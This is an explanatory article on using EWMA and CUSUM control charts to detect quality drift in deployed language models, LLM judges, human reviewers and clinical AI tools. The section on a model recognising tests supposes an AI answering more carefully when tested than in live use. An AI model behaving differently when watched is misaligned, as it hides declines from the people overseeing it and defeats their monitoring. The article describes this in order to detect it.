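The anchors are reliable only if the judge treats them like current answers, but a judge's accuracy varies with the type of mistake. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven judge models to choose the better of two answers, one of which had a planted error. On 245 difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but chose correctly in only 59.2% of the cases where the worse answer left out an important qualification.

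Suppose the assistant's pass rate falls by 2 points because it starts to leave out exceptions when it explains the refund policy, and the judge catches only 60% of these omissions. The observed rate then falls by 1.1 points instead of 1.5. Old anchors contain few such omissions, so they would not reveal the problem. The team therefore needs to keep adding recent answers with human grades to the anchor set.

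The judge can also make performance appear to change when it hasn't. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) notes that judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers. An update that makes the assistant wordier but no better may therefore raise its pass rate. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and close agreement with human graders did not prevent this. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

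Two methods published in 2026 use a small number of human grades to correct for judge error. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates from a human-graded sample and use them to test whether a model's failure rate is below a required level. They use the formula above, written in terms of failures instead of passes. Their test allows for the uncertainty in these estimates, which can be large. If people grade 100 random answers from the assistant, only about 10 will be bad, so the estimate of b will be very rough. Even with 10,000 judged answers, the corrected pass rate then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 3.0 points for the 100 human grades alone.

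With a better judge that passed 99% of good answers and caught 95% of bad ones, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 1.3 points. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' proof that their method is more powerful than human grades alone only if the judge is good enough.

Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need separate estimates of a and b. The simplest version takes the average judge score over all answers and adds the average of human score minus judge score on the human-graded ones. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the assistant's original judge, the squared correlation is about 0.46.

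Correcting every daily point would make the chart much slower to detect drift. With 25 human grades among the 400 judged answers, the corrected daily rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The raw judge score's standard deviation is 1.65 points, equivalent to 2.2 points of true pass rate. The company would do better to chart the raw score for early warning, use anchors to monitor the judge, and correct the average once a month, when it has 750 human grades and the standard error is about 0.8 points.

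### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did much to raise public concern about drift in language models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported.

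All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, describes a second test with 500 composite numbers. In that test, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The critique concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had lost ability.

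Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The critique used different composites, so its results don't necessarily conflict with the March version's 84%. To prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit, the critique excluded any number with a factor below 30. The revised paper drew from all composites in the tested range, about 19 in 20 of which have such a factor. The March version could probably recognise many composites with small factors but not those without.

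The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for monitoring than it did in that debate. A company whose customers get wrong answers has a problem even if a differently worded prompt would produce the right ones. However, the team needs a test set whose correct answers include both yes and no, and it should chart how often the model gives each answer. Otherwise, a shift in the model's guesses can look like a collapse or an improvement in its ability.

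Answer length would also have revealed the change. The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version skipped the reasoning, so its average answer fell from 638 characters to 4. In the coding test, the researchers counted an answer as a success only if a program could run it directly, so correct code with extra text around it counted as a failure. This measure suits a company that feeds the answers straight into another program, but not a developer who reads them.

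Comparing two dates can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals, producing the kind of regular series that an EWMA chart needs.

### Quality losses that suppliers missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that reduced the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. From August 5, the company mistakenly sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on August 29 sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Two other faults began on August 25 and 26.

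Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Whether a chart would have caught the routing error depends on how much worse the misrouted answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose misrouting lowered their pass rate by 20 points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.16 points. For the customer-service company, which grades 400 conversations a day, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and an EWMA chart would have almost no chance of detecting it within a month. The supplier would need to grade about 35,000 answers a day for the same fall to equal one standard deviation,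 which a chart with λ = 0.2 detects in 10.5 days on average. With 16% of requests misrouted, the pass rate would fall by 3.2 points, and even the customer-service company's chart would detect the fall in about 4 days if it lasted.

Separate charts for different parts of the service would have been far more sensitive. Under the same assumption, if Anthropic had graded 100 short requests a day handled by the long-input servers, the pass rate would have been 20 percentage points below normal, which is more than six standard deviations. The chart would probably have signalled on the first day. But someone would have had to think of dividing the traffic by both input length and server type.

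Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, a symptom that software can count easily. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Live testing matters because tests that bypass the system assigning requests to servers can't detect faults in it.

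Anthropic had a similar problem in March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. After the instruction to write less had gone live, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction.

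A customer who ran a fixed set of questions through Anthropic's API would not have detected the changes, which affected the coding product but not the underlying service. The discarded-reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that always started new sessions would have missed it even in the coding product. The charted measure has to come from the same product, settings and kind of session that people use.

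Independent tracking is possible, but the samples are often small. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that uses Claude Code directly and gives it 50 programming problems a day. At that sample size, the pass rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, which implies a daily standard deviation of about 7 points. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.05 would take more than a month on average to detect it with 50 problems a day, but the instruction to write less was live for only four days. With 1,400 problems a day, a chart with λ = 0.2 would detect the drop in about 3 days.

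### Checking whether the model has changed

A customer can look for a change in the model without measuring its quality. Chauvin and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They send the letter "x" several times, each time requesting one token of output and the logarithms of the highest probabilities. They average the logarithms for each token and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. They then shuffle the results between the two dates many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

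In tests on five small models, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Hourly checks cost an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten suppliers for more than four months. At six suppliers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year.

Only 23% of the services reachable through one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses services that return only text. With either kind of service, a detected change may be harmless or even an improvement, but it gives the team a date to compare with the EWMA quality chart and a reason to run extra tests. Change detection of this kind can't replace the quality chart, since it doesn't detect data drift or concept drift.

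### When a model recognises a test

A fixed set of test questions is useful only if the model answers them as it would answer customers' messages. Test questions often look different from those messages. They may be tidier, have a single clear answer, or arrive in the same order every morning. A model that recognises these differences could answer more carefully during the test than in live use. The chart would then stay flat while live performance declined, and collecting more test results would not reveal the decline.

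The same pattern can arise even if the model does not recognize the test questions. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a supplier might serve different versions of a model depending on the type of request, so the test questions and the customers' questions could go to different versions.

The company can look for this problem by charting the difference between the live pass rate and the fixed-set pass rate. With daily standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.008, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.017. If the live rate falls by 2 points while the fixed-set rate stays the same, the difference shifts by about 1.2 standard deviations, which a chart with λ = 0.2 detects in about 8 days.

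A growing difference between test and live results may mean that the model recognises tests or that live questions have become harder. The company can check by taking recent live questions, removing personal details, and submitting each one twice, once in the test set's format and once as an ordinary conversation. If the model passes more often in the test format, presentation is affecting the results. The company can also make its regular tests harder to recognise by using real customer wording and spreading the questions through the day. An agent's test environment, including its files, tools and accounts, also has to look realistic.

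### Monitoring as change-point detection

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring should check whether a system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether each answer is good. Detecting such changes falls under change-point detection, the branch of statistics that includes EWMA and CUSUM charts.

Xie represents each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, and converts it into a score Z_t for a property such as reliability or safety. A detection statistic W_t summarises the scores so far, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first time when

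W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

where the team chooses the threshold b to control false alarms. A one-sided EWMA chart fits this description. The statistic is the distance of the EWMA below its baseline, in standard deviations, and the threshold is L.

Scores from one conversation are not independent, because a user's next prompt depends on the last answer, an agent's next action depends on what its tools returned, and people change how they write as they learn what works. If the company grades ten answers from each of 40 conversations, it gets less information than from one answer in each of 400 conversations, and limits from the binomial formula will be too narrow. Xie recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis, which for the assistant means one grade per conversation.

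Xie also lists more sources of drift than studies of classifiers usually consider. Besides the prompts and the model, drift can come from retrieved documents, tools, user feedback or the refusal policy. After an alarm, earlier estimates of how reliable the system's confidence is may no longer hold, so the team may have to recalculate them. The paper is a discussion piece with no experiments, and it doesn't mention EWMA or recommend a particular score or chart.

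No published study seems to have run an EWMA chart on a deployed language model and reported its false alarms and detection delays. The nearest work uses other methods, such as Helm and colleagues' Shewhart-type charts for simulated agents and Zhou and colleagues' betting monitors. The case for EWMA here rests on its known behaviour with any series of scores that has a stable baseline, and each team has to check that its own data has one.

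Commercial monitoring tools mostly do something else. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, they have settled on two ways of comparing distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a continuous measure, such as answer length. The Population Stability Index compares the share of results in each category before and after:

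PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i)

where p_i is the old share of category i and q_i is the new one. When the assistant's pass rate falls from 90% to 88%, the index is only 0.004. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as unimportant, and the pass rate would have to fall below 79% to reach that level. The index also takes no account of sample size, so 88% gives the same value after one day as after a year.

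## Charting the people who review or operate AI systems

Some AI systems act only after a person approves their decisions. Suppose the company's assistant proposes refunds, and a reviewer approves or overrides each one. The reviewer's performance can also drift. After months of mostly correct proposals, the reviewer may approve more of them, spend less time on each, or get worse at noticing mistakes.

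### Override rates, agreement and review time

The override rate is the share of the AI's proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes. It is easy to collect, but it can fall either because the AI is making fewer mistakes or because the reviewer is catching fewer of them. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 proposals a week, 100 of which are wrong, and catches 90% of the wrong ones. That makes 90 overrides, if we ignore correct proposals that the reviewer overrides by mistake. If overrides later fall to 60, the AI may have improved to about 67 wrong proposals a week, with the reviewer still catching 90% of them, or it may still be making 100, with the reviewer catching only 60. About 7 wrong proposals a week get through in the first case and 40 in the second, but the chart of the override rate looks the same in both.

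The company can also ask a second person to review a sample of proposals without seeing the first decision. If both reviewers independently catch 90% of wrong proposals, they agree on 98.2% of all proposals. If the first reviewer's catch rate drops to 60%, agreement falls only to 95.8%, because both still approve the correct proposals. Agreement on only the proposals that at least one reviewer overrode is more sensitive, falling from 82% to 56%. Neither figure reliably reveals a decline if both reviewers get worse together, since two people who approve everything agree on every proposal.

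A drop in review time is ambiguous, much like a change in the override rate, because people also get faster with practice. A few long cases can dominate the average, so it is better to chart the logarithm of review time. A count of approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the case is less ambiguous.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test item with a known answer, placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. The company could take a refund the assistant once got wrong, change the customer's details, and put it in the queue. The catch rate is the share of planted errors the reviewer catches, and it doesn't depend on how often the assistant is wrong. If the override rate falls while the catch rate holds steady, the assistant has probably improved. If both fall, the reviewer is checking less well. This works only if the planted errors resemble the ones the assistant makes now.

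Some seeded cases should be correct proposals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overriding everything. The software must also cancel any seeded refund that the reviewer approves.

Suppose a reviewer gets 20 planted errors a week and normally catches 90%. The weekly catch rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067. With λ = 0.1, the long-run standard deviation of the EWMA is 0.067 × √(0.1/1.9) = 0.0154, so with L = 2.7 the lower limit is

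0.90 − 2.7 × 0.0154 = 0.858

If the true catch rate falls to 0.80, the expected EWMA after t weeks is 0.90 − 0.10 × (1 − 0.9^t). It falls to 0.859 in week 5 and crosses the limit in week 6, at 0.853. A Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits would signal only when the reviewer caught 13 or fewer of the 20 in a week, which would take about 12 weeks on average.

With both limits, this design has an ARL0 of about 370 weeks for normally distributed results, so one reviewer's chart would give a false alarm about every seven years on average. A company with 50 reviewers would get one about every seven weeks.

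Airports already test their staff this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners get little feedback, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. The false threats help with both problems and measure each screener's hit rate, which averaged 88% at the airport studied. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. An EWMA chart of the same data could detect a fall from 95% to just above the minimum, which the minimum alone would miss.

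### Adjusting for harder cases

Reviewers don't all get equally difficult cases. Suppose half of a reviewer's seeded cases are easy, with a normal catch rate of 98%, and half are hard, with a rate of 82%. If the mix changes to 5 easy and 15 hard cases a week, the expected catch rate drops from 90% to 86%. The EWMA then stays close to 0.86, just above its lower limit of 0.858, and often crosses that limit even though the reviewer is working as well as before.

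Statisticians who chart surgeons have the same problem, because some surgeons operate on sicker patients. Their solution is to chart each outcome minus the outcome predicted for that case. Let y_i be 1 if patient i dies and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the probability of death predicted from the patient's condition before surgery. The risk-adjusted EWMA is

z_i = λ(y_i − p_i) + (1−λ)z_(i−1)

with z_0 = 0. If the predictions are right, each difference averages zero however ill the patients are. Its variance is p_i(1−p_i), so the variance of the EWMA follows the same kind of running update as for uneven samples:

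v_i = λ²p_i(1−p_i) + (1−λ)²v_(i−1)

The control limits are L√v_i above and below zero. For a reviewer, y_i is 1 if they caught the error and 0 if they missed it, and p_i is the usual catch rate for that kind of case. A chart value below zero means the reviewer has recently been catching fewer errors than usual.

The predictions must not depend on anything the reviewer controls. If the model used review time as a predictor, a reviewer who rushed would have a lower expected catch rate, and the adjustment would hide the decline. The model can also go out of date. *The monitoring and improvement of surgical outcome quality* (2015) warns that as surgery improves, an old model starts to overestimate the risk of a bad outcome, which makes everyone look good. But continually re-estimating the model can hide a decline shared by all the company's reviewers, as a moving baseline does.

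### The cardiac surgery data

*Risk-adjusted survival time monitoring with an updating exponentially weighted moving average* (Steiner and Jones, 2009) applies a risk-adjusted EWMA chart to 6,994 heart operations at one surgical centre from 1992 to 1998. Within 30 days of surgery, 461 patients (6.6%) died. The chart scores each patient before the 30 days are up by comparing what has happened so far with the probability of death by that day, and it updates the score as time passes. A low-risk patient who died on day 10 scored 0.99, and a very high-risk one scored 0.72. Surviving all 30 days scored −0.02 for the low-risk patient and −0.41 for the very high-risk one, so a surgeon gets more credit when a high-risk patient survives.

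In a simulation, the odds of death doubled, and the charts' limits gave a median of 1,000 days until a false alarm. The chart of observed minus expected deaths took a median of 60 days to signal. A chart of scores based on likelihood ratios took 56 days, but the average score is harder for clinicians to interpret. A CUSUM that counted each death at once took 58 days, and one that waited until 30 days after surgery took 77 days.

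On the real data, Steiner and Jones used likelihood-ratio scores and took the first two years as the baseline. The EWMA and both CUSUMs signalled around the middle of 1995. Looking back, Steiner and Jones saw no lasting change and concluded that the signals were most likely false alarms.

*Monitoring risk-adjusted medical outcomes allowing for changes over time* (Steiner and Mackay, 2014) later used the same data to follow one of the centre's seven surgeons through 330 operations, also with λ = 0.01. This surgeon's estimated death rate for a standard patient rose after about the middle of 1995, and by September its 95% confidence band lay entirely above the expected 4.1%. One surgeon's decline may therefore have contributed to the signal for the whole centre. The evidence is weaker than the band suggests, because Steiner and Mackay chose this surgeon for having the most interesting results.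 Also, a 95% band checked after every operation has far more than a 5% chance of excluding the true rate at some point.

A better prediction model can make the chart more sensitive by leaving less unexplained variation. Noor-ul-Amin, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, replaced the usual survival model with a machine-learning one and reported much shorter delays on the same surgical data. For λ = 0.1, an ARL0 of 370 and a simulated shift of 0.03, the average delay was 102 patients instead of 204. However, they simulated the shift by adding the same constant to both models' residuals. If the new model's residuals vary less, that constant is a larger shift relative to their spread. Their tables also give two different average delays, 59 and 6, for the same setting, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

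### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in November and December 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

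The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

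The main objection is that the study was observational. After AI was introduced, the dates decided at random who got it, but the comparison of before with after was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, which limits any adjustment for this change. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Patients with fewer adenomas would produce that pattern, but less careful doctors could too. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating.

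An EWMA chart of the combined weekly detection rate might have raised an alarm by the end of the study. With about 50 unassisted examinations a week, the fall of 6 points is 0.94 standard deviations of the weekly rate. A chart with λ = 0.1 and an ARL0 of 500 would detect this fall in about 11 weeks on average if the baseline were known exactly. But the baseline came from only about three months of data, and its standard error of 1.6 points is larger than the EWMA's standard deviation of 1.5 points. Diko and colleagues' limits for 30 baseline samples and λ = 0.2 would lie 1.23 weekly standard deviations from the centre, which is more than the size of the fall.

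Charts of individual doctors would have been no use in that time, because the doctors averaged 34 unassisted examinations each after the AI was introduced, which gives a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. None of these charts could have shown the cause either. The AI was introduced within six weeks of the screening suspension, and an EWMA can't separate two changes so close together. A chart continued until screening resumed could still have shown whether detection recovered.

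Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each examination.

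Both results may be right, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of vigilance that fades once the AI is gone would fit both studies. The unassisted rate therefore needs its own chart while the AI is in use. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. The refund company could do this by hiding the assistant's proposal on a few cases a day.

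### Objections and replies

Charts of individuals detect declines slowly when samples are small. With 5 seeded cases a week instead of 20, a reviewer's expected EWMA after a fall to 0.80 crosses its limit in week 17 instead of week 6. A pooled chart for ten such reviewers would cross in week 3 if they all declined together, but it would probably miss a decline in only one of them. The company can add seeded cases for a reviewer whose EWMA is falling, as long as it recalculates the limits for the larger sample. It has less control over the number of natural outcomes, such as the results of a surgeon's 330 operations over two and a half years.

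Staff may also learn to recognise the seeded cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 false threat images, and 34% of the images appeared unrealistic in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through other items, and some were in places where no attacker would hide them. Screeners may notice fewer of these flaws at work, where they aren't looking for them. But if reviewers always caught the unrealistic 34% and caught 90% of seeded cases overall, a 10-point fall in their catch rate on the realistic cases would lower the overall rate by only 6.6 points. The expected EWMA would then cross its limit in week 10 instead of week 6.

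How realistic the test cases look depends heavily on how the company builds them. Among threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags. For the refund reviewers, real past mistakes with new customer details should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The company should vary when the cases appear and retire each one after use. It can also have experts recheck a sample of approved live refunds. If the experts find more missed errors while the catch rate on seeded cases stays high, reviewers may be recognising the tests.

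The objection about surveillance is harder to answer with statistics. People who fear a bad score may override too much or resent the work. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which feedback improves motivation and performance, and suggest that false threats could help screeners in this way, but their study didn't test it. The company should tell reviewers that seeded cases exist, show them their own results promptly, and check for harder cases or a heavier workload before it blames anyone for a signal. Reviewers should also be able to understand the charts, because they have less reason to avoid hard cases if they can see that the chart allows for them. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, note that surgeons without statistical training can read a plot of observed minus expected outcomes.

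## Evidence from clinical AI

Hospitals charted surgeons' results long before they used AI models, and researchers have since applied the same methods to the models. But according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

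### Matching the chart to the change

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* how a hospital could use control charts to monitor an AI model that stays fixed after approval. Their example is a system that predicts a patient's blood pressure in the next 15 minutes to warn of acute hypotension, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Its errors count as common-cause variation if they match the manufacturer's specification, for example that 95% of predictions fall within 5 mmHg of the true value. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history no longer predicts later pressure in the same way, and the extra errors this produces count as special-cause variation.

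The right chart depends on what has changed:

| Change to detect | Suggested method |
| --- | --- |
| A single very unusual observation | Shewhart chart |
| A lasting shift in one input or in the average prediction error | EWMA or CUSUM |
| A change in how several inputs relate to one another | MEWMA, multivariate CUSUM or Hotelling's T² |
| A change of unknown size in the relation between inputs and outcome | Generalised likelihood ratio test |
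| A change in the average gradient of the model's training loss | Fluctuation test |

The likelihood ratio test compares the original model with one refitted to the data after each possible date of change. It therefore responds only to concept drift, whereas accuracy can also fall because the patient population has changed. Feng and colleagues suggest charting the inputs and the prediction errors separately to help distinguish these causes. If outcomes arrive late, they suggest using an earlier substitute, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

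The researchers illustrated this with a simulation in which one new patient arrived at each time point. At point 30, the patients' average starting blood pressure shifted slightly, and the relation between inputs and outcome shifted more. The researchers ran CUSUM charts of the two inputs and of the prediction errors, and got a signal at point 35. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across the three was about 14% if they were independent. This was a single simulated run with a change the researchers chose, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

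### A year of blood culture predictions

In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. The model ran on live patient data in the records system of Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022, and doctors couldn't see its predictions. It covered 3,035 emergency visits, 13.4% of which had a positive culture.

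The researchers charted three monthly measures. The AUC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. The area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how well the model identifies the uncommon positive cases, averaged 0.41. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged 0.10. They plotted each measure on an individuals chart, which is a Shewhart chart with one value per period, and on a moving-range chart, which shows the difference between consecutive months.

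None of the performance charts signalled, and an update to February 2023 gave the same result. The only signal came from the share of patients admitted to hospital, which fell below its expected range. Schinkel and colleagues suggest that it fell because the hospital was relaxing its COVID-19 rules and patients were arriving less ill. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The researchers conclude that the model was robust to a changing environment, but their charts could have detected only a large decline. With about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures a month, chance alone gives the monthly AUC a standard deviation of about 0.05. Limits three standard deviations from a mean of 0.78 would be near 0.63 and 0.93. If the AUC had fallen permanently from 0.78 to 0.73, a Shewhart chart would have taken 44 months on average to signal. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 and an ARL0 of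 500 would have taken about 10 months if the baseline were known exactly. It was not known exactly in this study, because the researchers calculated the limits from the same months they were judging.

### An EWMA of forecasting errors

Lim, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Management*, used an EWMA chart to monitor a model that forecasts daily patient arrivals at a Singapore emergency department. The study covers 1.7 million visits from 2010 to 2022. The researchers trained the first forecasting model on data from 2010–2013, used its errors in 2014 to set the chart's mean and limits, and then replayed the later years week by week.

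The paper sets the limits two standard deviations from the mean and counts a signal if at least four of a week's seven daily errors fall outside them. If the daily errors were independent and normally distributed, this would happen by chance in only about 1 week in 7,500. But successive EWMA values tend to cross a limit together, so applying the rule to smoothed errors would give far more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the paper states the rule in terms of the errors themselves but calls the chart an EWMA, and its description gives no value for λ.

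The chart signalled 12 times between January 2020 and October 2022, including six times in the first four months of the pandemic. Lim and colleagues matched each signal to a national event, such as the closure of workplaces in April 2020 or a public holiday. Some matches are convincing, since emergency attendance did fall sharply in early 2020, but others are weak. For example, the researchers matched the first signal to health advisories and temperature checks for airport passengers, which would hardly change hospital attendance within a week. National events were so frequent during the pandemic that almost any date would have had a match, and the researchers don't list events that produced no signal.

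After each signal, the system added the errors accumulated since the previous signal to its reference list, dropped the oldest, and calculated new limits. Like the moving limits described earlier, these can shift to include the errors from a lasting fault, and they also widen. Suppose the list holds 365 errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 patients, so the upper limit is 40. The forecast then becomes too low by an average of 60 patients a day. Once 90 of the 365 errors come from the faulty period, their mean is 15 and their standard deviation is 33. The upper limit is then about 80, so a typical error of 60 falls inside the limits.

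Lim and colleagues link the smaller number of signals in 2021 and 2022 to Singapore's adaptation to the pandemic. The typical forecasting error did fall, from 25 patients in 2020 to 21 in 2022, but there may also have been fewer signals because the errors of 2020 had widened the control limits.

### Charting images and outputs

Zamzmi and colleagues built a radiology monitor that measures how similar each incoming image's embedding is to the average for the training images. They tested single images against three-sigma limits and used a CUSUM for the daily average. They simulated 60 days of 100 images each and raised the share of unsuitable images after day 30.

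| Unsuitable images | Sensitivity, single images | Specificity, single images | Daily share after the change | First CUSUM signal after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT slices in the wrong orientation | 98.5% | 88.4% | 3–5% | 2 days |
| Scans other than chest X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% | 2–4% | No delay |
| Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 85.1% | 3–5% | Within a day |

A Shewhart chart of the daily averages was slower. It first signalled on day 34 in the CT test, and most later days fell back inside its limits.

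The figures for children's X-rays show why a single flagged image is a poor alarm. If 4 of a day's 100 images come from children, the monitor flags about 3 of them, along with 14 of the 96 adult images. Three-sigma limits should flag only about 0.3% of normal images, so the limits set on the training data did not suit the new images. The CUSUM also gave false alarms in this test before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that their method can't identify the cause of a drift. An alarm that coincides with a rise in children's X-rays could also come from a different scanner or hospital.

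A monitor can chart the model's outputs instead. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial products on stored chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. They charted the outputs for 898 X-rays from only one site, because the other site's monitoring data had passed the 30-day retention limit before anyone extracted them.

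For each finding that a product can report, such as a mass, the researchers used the patient's age and sex to estimate the chance of a positive output. They then used an adjusted CUSUM to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. They simulated 5,000 stable series to set each limit, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study.

The charts signalled for four findings. One product began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other reported mediastinal mass more often. Luis and colleagues did not compare these outputs with confirmed diagnoses. They acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance because they did not correct for the number of charts. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce four signals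 on average. Neither supplier updated its software during the study, so a real change would have to come from the X-rays.

They also flagged 78 unusual images, most of which had quality problems such as poor positioning. This number is not evidence of drift, because the researchers set a threshold that slightly fewer than a tenth of the images would exceed.

A rate of positive outputs is only a proxy for accuracy. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a model detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It gives a positive output for 13.5% of patients. If the condition comes to affect 15% of patients, the rate rises to about 18%, although the model is as accurate as before. If the model instead starts to miss more cases and raise more false alarms, the rate can stay at 13.5% because the two changes offset each other.

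The proxy can also be insensitive. If the model's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, its positive rate falls only to 9.5%, and the odds of a positive output fall by a third. A CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the odds would accumulate evidence of this change at about a fifth of its intended speed.

FAMOS also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's findings. Four readers per site each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was steady at one site. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, by a regression estimate, but no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limits. Without confirmed diagnoses, the rise could mean either growing overreliance or a justified increase in trust.

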